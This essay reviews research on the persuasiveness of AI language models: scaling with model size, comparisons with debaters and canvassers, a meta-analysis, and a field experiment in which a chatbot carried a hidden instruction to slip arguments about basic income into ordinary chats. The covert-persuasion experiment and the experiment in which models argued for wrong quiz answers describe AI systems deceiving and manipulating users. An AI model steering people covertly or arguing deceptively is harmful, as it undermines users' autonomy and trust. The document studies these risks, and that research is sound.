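This is a better argument for levelling off than a slightly better-fitting curve, because it offers a mechanism. It would also mean that the slope of 1.26 partly reflects how bad tiny models are. (Leaving out the very smallest, which often wrote nonsense, didn't change the main result.)

However, the analysis wasn't preregistered, and the researchers didn't randomly assign size or task completion. They say the inference "should be held lightly", since something else that improves with size could explain the pattern. Size and task completion also rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects with only 24 models. Size could still have a substantial effect of its own even though the adjusted estimate isn't significant.

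The score is also crude. A dull message and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3 if they are readable and argue for the right side, so a perfect score is little evidence of whether a model's messages could be more persuasive. There seems to be room for improvement, because the effects of individual messages still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for differences between models and issues. Some of this variation comes from small models' failures, but a model that consistently wrote the better messages could be much more persuasive.

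### What size adds in conversation

The British study gives a second estimate of the effect of model size. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments that tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in total. They analyzed the effect of size using 17 models without special training in persuasion.

They measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Ten times as much compute added 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) to the effect of a conversation. The 2.9 points from the single-message study is for ten times as many parameters. A developer who increases parameters and text in equal proportion needs only about 3.2 times as many parameters to use ten times the compute. At the single-message study's rate, that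 increase would add about 1.5 points, so the two studies nearly agree.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a cleaner comparison, because the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained on about the same amount of text, and the researchers gave them the same post-training. The larger model was more persuasive by 3.5 points (2.3 to 4.7) in the first experiment and by 2.2 points (1.1 to 3.2) in the second. The single-message slope would predict 4.9 points for this difference in size. The smaller gains are some support for the idea that persuasiveness levels off as models grow, although the fiftyfold increase in size still made the model between 37% and 66% more persuasive.

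The researchers again compared a straight line with a more flexible curve. Across all 17 models, the two predicted about equally well. Among the models they had given the same post-training, the flexible curve predicted better by 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance, so they kept the straight line. They used it to forecast that ten times the compute of the leading models would add 1.59 points to an effect of 10.6 points, and that a hundred times would add 3.19. The single-message study's forecast instead used a curve that levels off, and neither study's data clearly showed which shape was right.

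Commercial models with their developers' own post-training showed no reliable effect of size. Ten times the compute added 0.32 points, but the interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes the 1.83 points found for models with uniform post-training. A direct comparison found that the effect of compute differed between the two groups, though the interval for the difference only just excluded zero. Differences in post-training may hide the effect of size. For example, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both had an effect of 8.45 points, although GPT-4o used about 15 times as much compute.

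### More persuasion without a bigger model

In the same experiments, the researchers tried several ways of making models more persuasive without changing their size. The table compares the effects of these methods with the gains forecast from increasing model size. Some of the starting effects are averages, so the percentages are approximate.

| Change | Gain in scale points | 95% interval | Relative gain |
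|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute (forecast) | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 15% |
| A hundred times the compute (forecast) | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.3 | 30% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 | 27% |
| Choosing the most promising reply, Llama models | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 | 32% |
| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 6% |
| Training on persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 4% |
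| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 | 40% |

The largest gain came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size and differ only in post-training. If so, a hundredfold increase in compute would add slightly less persuasiveness than OpenAI's post-training changes did in under eight months. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute.

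The researchers' own post-training had mixed results. Further training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. This null result is informative because the top of the interval is below the strict threshold. Using a reward model did work. This second model, which also picked replies in the personalisation tests, scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the most promising.

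The often-quoted gain of 51% is the best case and matches the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points with the reward model. It was then more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter version without a reward model, and about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. In a summary published by the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg concludes that further training can make even tiny, publicly downloadable models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

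But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model matched GPT-4o with GPT-4o choosing its replies. When the researchers only trained the small model on persuasive conversations, without the reward model, its effect was 6.7 points. The match with GPT-4o shows that a small model can write very persuasive replies if a reward model selects them, but not that someone with only a laptop could get the same effect, though a smaller reward model might also work.

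The reward model helped commercial models much less, and the top of that interval is close to the strict threshold. The researchers suggest that this is because commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from, so the small gain may not mean that the best models are near a limit. They also didn't use the reward model's scores to train the main model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The 0.6 points therefore measure one fairly weak method, not the most a company could achieve by training a model to persuade.

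Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method. The researchers gave models one of eight prompts, including a basic one that told the model to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points with the basic prompt to 10.6, a larger gain than the one forecast from ten times the compute. Prompts to use some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which appeals to their values.

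Hackenburg and colleagues think information explains most of these results. They counted the factual claims in each conversation and found that prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was also lower, at 62% with that prompt compared with 78% with others.

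The researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or the structure of its argument. Across prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasiveness is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. But if information is what persuades people, that could explain why size seemed to matter so little in the single-message study, because a 200-word message has room for only a few facts, even if the model could supply many more. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggested that larger models might have abilities that don't show in a message of that length.

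They also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. To avoid picking lucky results, they used one part of the data to predict which combinations would work best and another to measure the effect. The best combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. This 6.5-point gain exceeds even the lenient threshold. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, getting the same gain from size alone would take more than 10,000 times as much compute.

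So even if the evidence that size adds little holds up, future models could still be more persuasive, because companies change their models' post-training all the time and anyone can change a prompt. There may still be a limit to how far a conversation can move people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that predict one, but their experiments didn't find it.

### Evidence from newer models

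Neither of these studies tested a model released after spring 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change people's minds about nine controversial topics over several turns of conversation. More capable models were more persuasive, and models trained to reason at length did especially well. Less persuasive models sometimes strengthened people's original views. Capability depends on post-training as well as size, so these results are compatible with a small effect of size, but they count against the idea that persuasiveness has stopped improving.

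Chen and colleagues found that models from late 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas in their earlier experiments older models had done about as well as conventional persuasion. Some of this apparent progress between generations may come from the shorter videos used for comparison, because the comparison changed from a three-minute video of a teacher to advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

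The models ranked in mostly the same order on immigration and on the minimum wage, and that order didn't simply follow size or price. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster, cheaper line of models, did about as well as GPT-4.1 and better than Grok 4, xAI's leading model when it came out.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment with human experts also suggests that information matters. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it had and how quickly it could present it, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep improving both.

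## Did the studies that found parity show that models and humans persuade equally well?

A parity finding means that researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between a model and human persuaders. Most such findings concern models released before 2025, and in the largest direct contest since then, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested. One of the older findings rules out more than a small AI advantage, but only for short messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 compared with those of amateur writers. Others did not rule out an advantage of several scale points.

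### An average over twelve comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, which between them made 12 comparisons of a model with humans. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals:

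*g* = (average with AI − average with humans) / *SD* × (1 − 3/(4*df* − 1))

The last factor corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. *df* is the number of participants minus two, so with 300 people the correction lowers the result by only a quarter of a percent. A *g* of 0.1 means AI is ahead by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 scale points if the standard deviation is 25.

The pooled *g* was 0.02 (p = 0.53), with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. With a standard deviation of 25, that interval runs from −1.2 to 2.3 scale points. It rules out an average advantage of 5 points, the lenient threshold, but not one of 1 point, the strict threshold. It also narrowly fails to rule out an advantage of 2 points, which would be the relative threshold for a human effect of 6 points.

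An older meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found parity across 121 experiments with 53,977 people. But it covered many kinds of AI communicators, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, so it is weak evidence about today's language models.

### Why a narrow interval can hide large differences

If AI beat humans by 5 points in half of all settings and lost by 5 points in the other half, the average difference would be zero, and with enough studies the confidence interval around it would become arbitrarily narrow. But AI and humans would not persuade equally well in any setting, and a campaign would use AI in the settings where it persuades better.

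The 12 estimates differ a lot. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, which means that about three-quarters of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a prediction interval describes this spread. It gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, if that setting resembled the ones already studied.

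Calculating one requires τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. Hölbling and colleagues don't report τ, but their *I*² and sample sizes imply a value of about 0.10, assuming equal groups. (The same value reproduces the width of their confidence interval, which is a useful check.) The standard error of the average is 0.036, and the multiplier for 12 estimates is 2.23, so the 95% prediction interval is

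0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.10² + 0.036²), or about −0.21 to 0.26.

In scale points, the range for a new setting runs from 5 points behind humans to 6 points ahead. More studies would shrink the standard error of the average (0.036) but not the variation between settings (τ, 0.10). So the data rule out an average model advantage of 5 points, but models could still have an advantage of 6 points in the next setting tested. The range is rough because 12 estimates are too few to measure τ well.

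### What went into the average

The studies used different kinds of human persuader. Almost half of the 17,422 participants come from Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiments, and in the immigration experiment the human persuader was a teacher on video, who couldn't respond to participants. Some studies measured attitudes or behaviour, while two of the 12 estimates come from ratings of how effective vaccination messages seemed. Dividing by the standard deviation puts these results in the same unit, but they still measure different things.

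One of the seven studies is a quiz experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which the meta-analysis cites under an earlier title. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. With a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, the difference is a *g* of 0.38.

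Hölbling and colleagues seem to have entered a much lower number than 0.38. Their model of the differences between studies predicts −0.07 for this experiment. If they had entered 0.38, the prediction would be off by almost six standard errors, and the model would leave far more variation unexplained than they report. Their appendix also describes only one small study with a notably high effect, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They may have used the accuracy of people's answers, averaged over questions where the persuader was honest and questions where it lied, though this is a guess. That would give a value slightly below zero, because a better persuader raises accuracy when it is honest and lowers it when it lies. Using 0.38 instead would raise the pooled estimate to about 0.06 and increase the variation between studies.

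The meta-analysis also tested whether the model used, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject explained the disagreement between studies. None of these factors was significant alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but the researchers fitted five coefficients and an intercept to only 12 estimates. In an ordinary regression, five predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain, on average, 45% of the variation among 12 numbers by chance.

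The factors also overlap. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates come from single messages, and all the Claude estimates come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, with two estimates from political debates and two from health stories. The combined model implies that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4 by 0.22 standard deviations, which is hard to believe, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may be overfitted. It provides good evidence that results differ between settings, but not good evidence about why.

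Egger's test, which checks whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones, was significant here (p = 0.018). Such a difference could arise if researchers tended to publish small studies only when the results were striking. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many unpublished studies are missing, added none, and from this Hölbling and colleagues infer a low risk of publication bias. That is too confident, since both methods are unreliable with a dozen studies that differ this much. If small studies with good results for AI are over-represented, the true average is lower than 0.02. If the small studies instead tested more persuasive set-ups, the pooled average understates how persuasive those set-ups are.

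The average doesn't depend much on which studies are included. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants and found a *g* of 0.01. The upper bound is less stable. When Hölbling and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed studies, *g* was 0.046 and the upper bound was 0.145, or 3.6 scale points. They also had to drop four studies because they couldn't get the necessary statistics.

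### GPT-3 against amateurs

The most informative parity result comes from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies in the meta-analysis. It reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. The first two compared messages from a model with messages from people. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages supporting a ban on smoking in public places, and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 supporting a ban on assault weapons. The human writers were ordinary Prolific workers who already supported the policy, and whoever wrote the most persuasive message would get a $100 bonus.

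| Policy | Model's effect | Amateurs' effect | Model minus amateurs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 0.26 | −1.60 to 2.12 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | −0.52 | −1.74 to 0.70 |

The smoking experiment alone can't rule out a model advantage of 2 points, which is more than half of the amateurs' effect. The weapons experiment meets the strict threshold. The precision-weighted average of the two differences is −0.3 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.7. This combined result also meets the strict threshold, and the upper end of its interval is less than a third of the amateurs' effect. So on these two policies, the models of 2022 had at most a very small advantage over amateurs.

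Bai and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, rather than running an equivalence test. The data favoured "no difference" by more than 20 to 1 for both policies. But a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. If it predicts a large one, the data can strongly favour "no difference" while a gap of 1 or 2 points remains possible. The intervals are easier to compare with a threshold.

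The researchers also tested a cheap way to improve the model's messages, which was to have other Prolific workers read five and pick the one they thought most persuasive. Over both policies, the chosen messages beat unselected ones by 0.94 points (−0.01 to 1.88), just short of significance, and beat the amateurs' messages by 0.56 points (−0.94 to 2.06). The second interval includes an advantage of 2 points, which would be large next to the amateurs' effects of 2.35 and 3.36. The tight limit therefore applies to a model whose messages nobody checks, and a campaign would probably check them.

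### GPT-4 against political consultants

Amateurs are a weak comparison group. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight consultants from American political firms for 18 messages on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportations, then tested them against messages from GPT-4 on 4,955 people. The article includes neither the consultants' pay nor an equivalence test.

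GPT-4 was more persuasive than the experts on average, although the study often counts as a parity result because its abstract describes GPT-4 as rivalling the experts and beating them on some issues. GPT-4's lead was 3.0 points (p = 0.006) when the messages argued for the stated position and 2.35 points (p = 0.032) when they argued against it. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these p-values are 0.9 to 5.2 and 0.2 to 4.5.

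All of GPT-4's significant wins came on right-leaning messages, such as those arguing that American elections are rigged. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been bad at arguing for things they don't believe. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 led by 0.9 points on elections, −0.1 on deportations and 1.5 on vaccines, and none of these differences was significant. This is the study's real parity finding, but it is imprecise, because the recovered intervals extend up to leads of 2.9, 2.0 and 4.6 points, respectively.

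The models' wins also call for some caution, because each side of each issue had only three human messages, and one weak message could have lowered the experts' average noticeably. The researchers point out that consultants normally work in teams, over weeks, and rarely write in this format.

### Giving the humans a reason to try

One objection to all these comparisons is that the humans had little reason to make an effort. Liu and colleagues addressed this in their quiz by paying 354 human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. They also paid quiz takers for correct answers, and for each question they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

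Claude's lead over these motivated humans was 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). It was 3.5 points when persuaders were honest (0.8 to 6.1) and 10.3 points when they lied (5.9 to 14.8). There was less room for a gap when persuaders were honest, because people already followed human persuaders to the right answer 85% of the time. On the deceptive questions, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points compared with people who took the quiz alone, almost twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders.

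A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had a null result overall. People followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the humans in the first experiment (p = 0.073). Liu and colleagues call this near-parity, but the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.7 percentage points, so DeepSeek's lead over humans could be almost as large as Claude's. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments.

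Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as people got to know the persuader. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no such drop. A short experiment may therefore overstate how persuasive AI is in a long relationship, at least when people can catch it lying.

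### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues went much further in their 2026 contest, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which British policy issues to argue about and spent about eight paid hours on research. The team also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

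The table shows effects in scale points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. All groups except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters earned more for each conversation the closer their effect came to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Their effect | AI's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
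| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Champion debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Even the bottoms of these intervals are above the strict threshold. The lead over random laypeople exceeds the lenient threshold as well. It also doesn't seem to depend on picking weak opponents within each group. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual humans, and the best was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. (The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, but a version without that adjustment led to the same conclusion.)

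For coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which wasn't significant. Since the interval includes a real improvement of 2 points, this null result doesn't show that humans can't learn from AI.

The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is a much better parity result than most. The interval allows a small lead above the strict threshold, but rules out one as large as a third of the debaters' effect.

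Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The link between the total number of claims and persuasion fits the earlier finding about prompts that produced more claims, though here too the researchers didn't set the number of claims directly.

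The donation experiment compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with AI (2.6 to 9.5), so larger gifts accounted for much of the difference.

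Most of the effect on attitudes had faded five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). AI still led by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), which could matter in a very close election but is much smaller than its lead on the day of the experiment. For donations, AI had no detectable lead at follow-up, although the interval for its lead extends to 5.0 pence.

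The format also favored the AI. The humans had to persuade strangers by typing, and they couldn't use prepared answers because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. People might do better when canvassing in person or talking with a friend.

### Were the earlier null results wrong?

GPT-3 probably did persuade about as well as amateur writers on the policies that Bai and colleagues tested, and no later result contradicts this. The DeepSeek result, GPT-4's ties with consultants on left-leaning messages, and Salvi and colleagues' debates against GPT-4 without personal data were all too imprecise to show equality. The meta-analysis estimates an average reasonably precisely, but that average combines settings where AI probably persuades better than humans with others where it does worse.

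Both the format and the model seem to have affected whether studies found parity. In the message studies, AI wrote about as much as people did. GPT-3's smoking messages averaged 189 words and the amateurs' 158, and the researchers told GPT-4 to write about 187 words because that was the consultants' average. Comparing messages of similar length makes sense if the aim is to compare writing skill, but it resembles the restriction that removed AI's lead over the coached debaters, so these studies may have excluded the main source of AI's advantage.

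Length can't explain the whole difference. The slowed-down AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version, which beat random laypeople by 8.2. This suggests the newer models would beat laypeople by about 4 points even at human speed and length, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no detectable lead. The comparison is indirect, and the newer models held conversations about British issues while the older ones wrote single messages about American ones. Still, the models themselves have more likely than not become more persuasive.

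### Equal persuasion at unequal scale

Even exact parity with humans would be a poor reason to expect limited risk. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and the debaters by 8.3, both above the lenient threshold, so a model that matched them would have a large effect.

Good human persuaders are also scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues needed an international search to find 56 elite debaters, who held 1,030 conversations in the first experiment. AppcoUK signed up 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. By comparison, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A 14-minute conversation with a canvasser paid £140 an hour also costs about £33, far more than running a model for the same conversation.

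The risk from AI persuasion depends on what it replaces. If a chatbot talks to people no canvasser would have reached, its whole effect is additional, and comparing it with humans is almost no help in predicting the size of that effect.

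## What does the small effect of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use rule out?

The best way to measure what a chatbot adds in everyday life is to compare its users with people nobody tried to persuade, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment. They found that slipping arguments into ordinary chats moves people far less than one open conversation does, and that their chatbot's average effect was below the lenient threshold of 5 points. An effect of 2 to 4 points remains possible, and a company that tried harder might achieve a larger one.

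### How the experiment worked

In June and July 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot the team had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For about four weeks people used it without any attempt to persuade them about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The researchers chose this issue because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money, and because they expected views on it to be easy to change.

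In August they randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to make its case briefly, only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and otherwise to behave normally. Because most participants supported basic income, the chatbot argued against it with 903 people and for it with 519.

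The final survey was completed by 2,566 people, about 81% of each group, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results. It asked three questions about basic income, which the researchers combined into an index. Everyone answered them twice, before and after a chat within the survey. The first answers show the effect of covert persuasion, because the other two groups had not yet encountered any persuasion. The second answers show the effect of the open conversation, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

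### Far weaker than an open conversation

The table converts the index to points on a scale from 0 to 100, using the researchers' figures, which imply that one standard deviation is about 34 points. The vote-like question presents a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal.

| Persuasion and outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper bound below 1 point? | Upper bound below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
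| Covert, index | 0.034 SD (1.2 scale points) | −0.000 to 0.069 SD (0 to 2.4) | No | Yes |
| Covert, vote-like question | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 | No | Yes |
| Open, index | 0.36 SD (12 scale points) | 0.305 to 0.412 SD (10 to 14) | No | No |
| Open, vote-like question | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 | No | No |

For the open conversation, the lower bound of each interval is at least twice the lenient threshold. The covert chatbot meets the lenient threshold on both outcomes but doesn't meet the strict threshold on either.

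The difference between covert and open persuasion is the firmest result in the experiment. Even when we compare the top of the covert interval with the bottom of the open one, eight weeks of covert persuasion had less than a quarter of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation on both outcomes. Velez and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found a gap of 0.31 SD (interval 0.242 to 0.374).

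However, people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, before its effect had time to fade. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect of chatbot conversations about candidates remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall to about 0.12 SD, three or four times the covert effect rather than ten. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect in the first survey was so small.

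### Why the index is more precise than the vote

The same people answered both outcome measures, but the covert effect is almost two standard errors from zero on the index and less than one on the vote-like question. This is partly because turning a five-point answer into a yes or no discards information. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting a measure at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data would.

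Using three questions also helps, because a careless answer to one of them matters less. In a door-to-door canvassing experiment about abortion, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, found that the correlation between people's earlier and later answers averaged 0.5 for a single question and reached 0.9 for an index of several questions. The higher this correlation, the more adjusting for earlier answers reduces the standard error. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's opinion on basic income. Their standard error was 0.018 SD, compared with the 0.04 SD or so that two groups of this size would normally give.

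The extra precision offers only limited reassurance about votes. At the open conversation's rate of 21 percentage points for 0.36 SD, the top of the covert interval, 0.069 SD, would correspond to about 4 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.7 that the result on the vote-like question leaves possible. The rate may be lower for small shifts, but this experiment can't show whether it is. A change of 3 or 4 points among a popular chatbot's users could decide a close race if enough voters used it.

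### A small positive result

The covert effect was statistically significant (p = 0.025), so it would be a mistake to call it null. The researchers predicted its direction and registered a one-sided test before collecting any outcome data.

A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, so the 95% interval only just includes zero. Researchers often distrust one-sided tests because they make it easier to get a significant result, but Lakens (2016) defends them when the prediction has a direction. This prediction clearly did, since a chatbot that argues for a position should move people towards it if it moves them at all.

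The evidence that the effect is above zero is modest, and another experiment of the same size could easily fail to detect it. For judging risk, the upper bound matters more than whether the effect is above zero. The title's phrase "little effect" is about right, but the study doesn't prove that covert persuasion doesn't work.

### Counting people the chatbot never reached

All the covert results in the table are intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not the treatment reached them. This keeps the groups comparable, because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't, but it also dilutes the effect. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who reach a fifth of the households on their list. If they persuade 5% of the people they talk to, the difference between the full groups is 1 percentage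 point.

The covert treatment was heavily diluted because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of that group's conversations. Participants in the whole experiment had about 64 conversations each during the eight weeks, so the topic came up about twice per person in the covert group, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

EMEA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2006), a guideline from Europe's medicines agency, explains that including every patient in the analysis is usually the cautious choice when a company wants to show that a drug works, because patients who don't take it dilute the estimated effect. When the aim is to show that two treatments are equivalent, the guideline warns that the same analysis is "generally not conservative", because careless delivery makes any two treatments look alike.

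Whether this warning applies here depends on the question. The intention-to-treat effect is the right measure of what a company would gain by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, because the company would also fail to reach many of its users. Measuring how persuasive the covert arguments were requires an estimate for the people who encountered them.

That estimate is the complier average causal effect, the average effect on people who receive the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. It equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the increase in the share of people reached. Among those who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60% who met the topic because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without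 taking that side. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives roughly the published figure of 0.068 SD, which has an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't have such a conversation. If a neutral mention of basic income also moved people a little, 0.068 is slightly too high. The top of the interval is 4.7 scale points, so the effect among the people who were reached only just meets the lenient threshold.

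### Too few arguments, or weak ones?

Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, which helps explain why the covert effect was so small. The chatbot may have argued too rarely, or its arguments may have had little effect on the people who heard them. People who did hear the arguments moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, and even the upper end of the interval for their effect is less than two-fifths of the open effect. If the chatbot had only argued too rarely, the two groups should have moved about equally. The tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion therefore combines a factor of two, because the chatbot's arguments reached only half the people, and a factor of about five, because they moved those people less.

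The models were capable of larger effects. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Concealment doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to persuasion either. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD (0.095 to 0.240) relative to the balanced one. That is half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, though the topics and comparison groups differ. After nine weeks, the shift had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer significant.

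A likelier explanation is that the chatbot wrote very little about basic income in the covert conversations. In those conversations, which were mainly about something else, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open ones. This fits the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues that conversations persuade by supplying a lot of information.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on, and predicted how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade. They used these predictions because comparing people by how many arguments they actually heard would be misleading, since those who talk a lot about money may differ in other ways that affect their views. People in the top third of predictions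 later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. The effect didn't increase with predicted exposure, changing by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

The researchers take this as a sign that the message did little to persuade those who received it. But the top of the interval, 0.038, is larger than the average effect of 0.034, so someone with one standard deviation more exposure could have moved twice as much as the average person. If every extra persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the most exposed third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the least exposed third, or between 0.01 and 0.02 SD per standard deviation of exposure. With a standard error of 0.021, the experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. The flat result is therefore inconclusive,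 and a company that increased exposure might well get a bigger effect.

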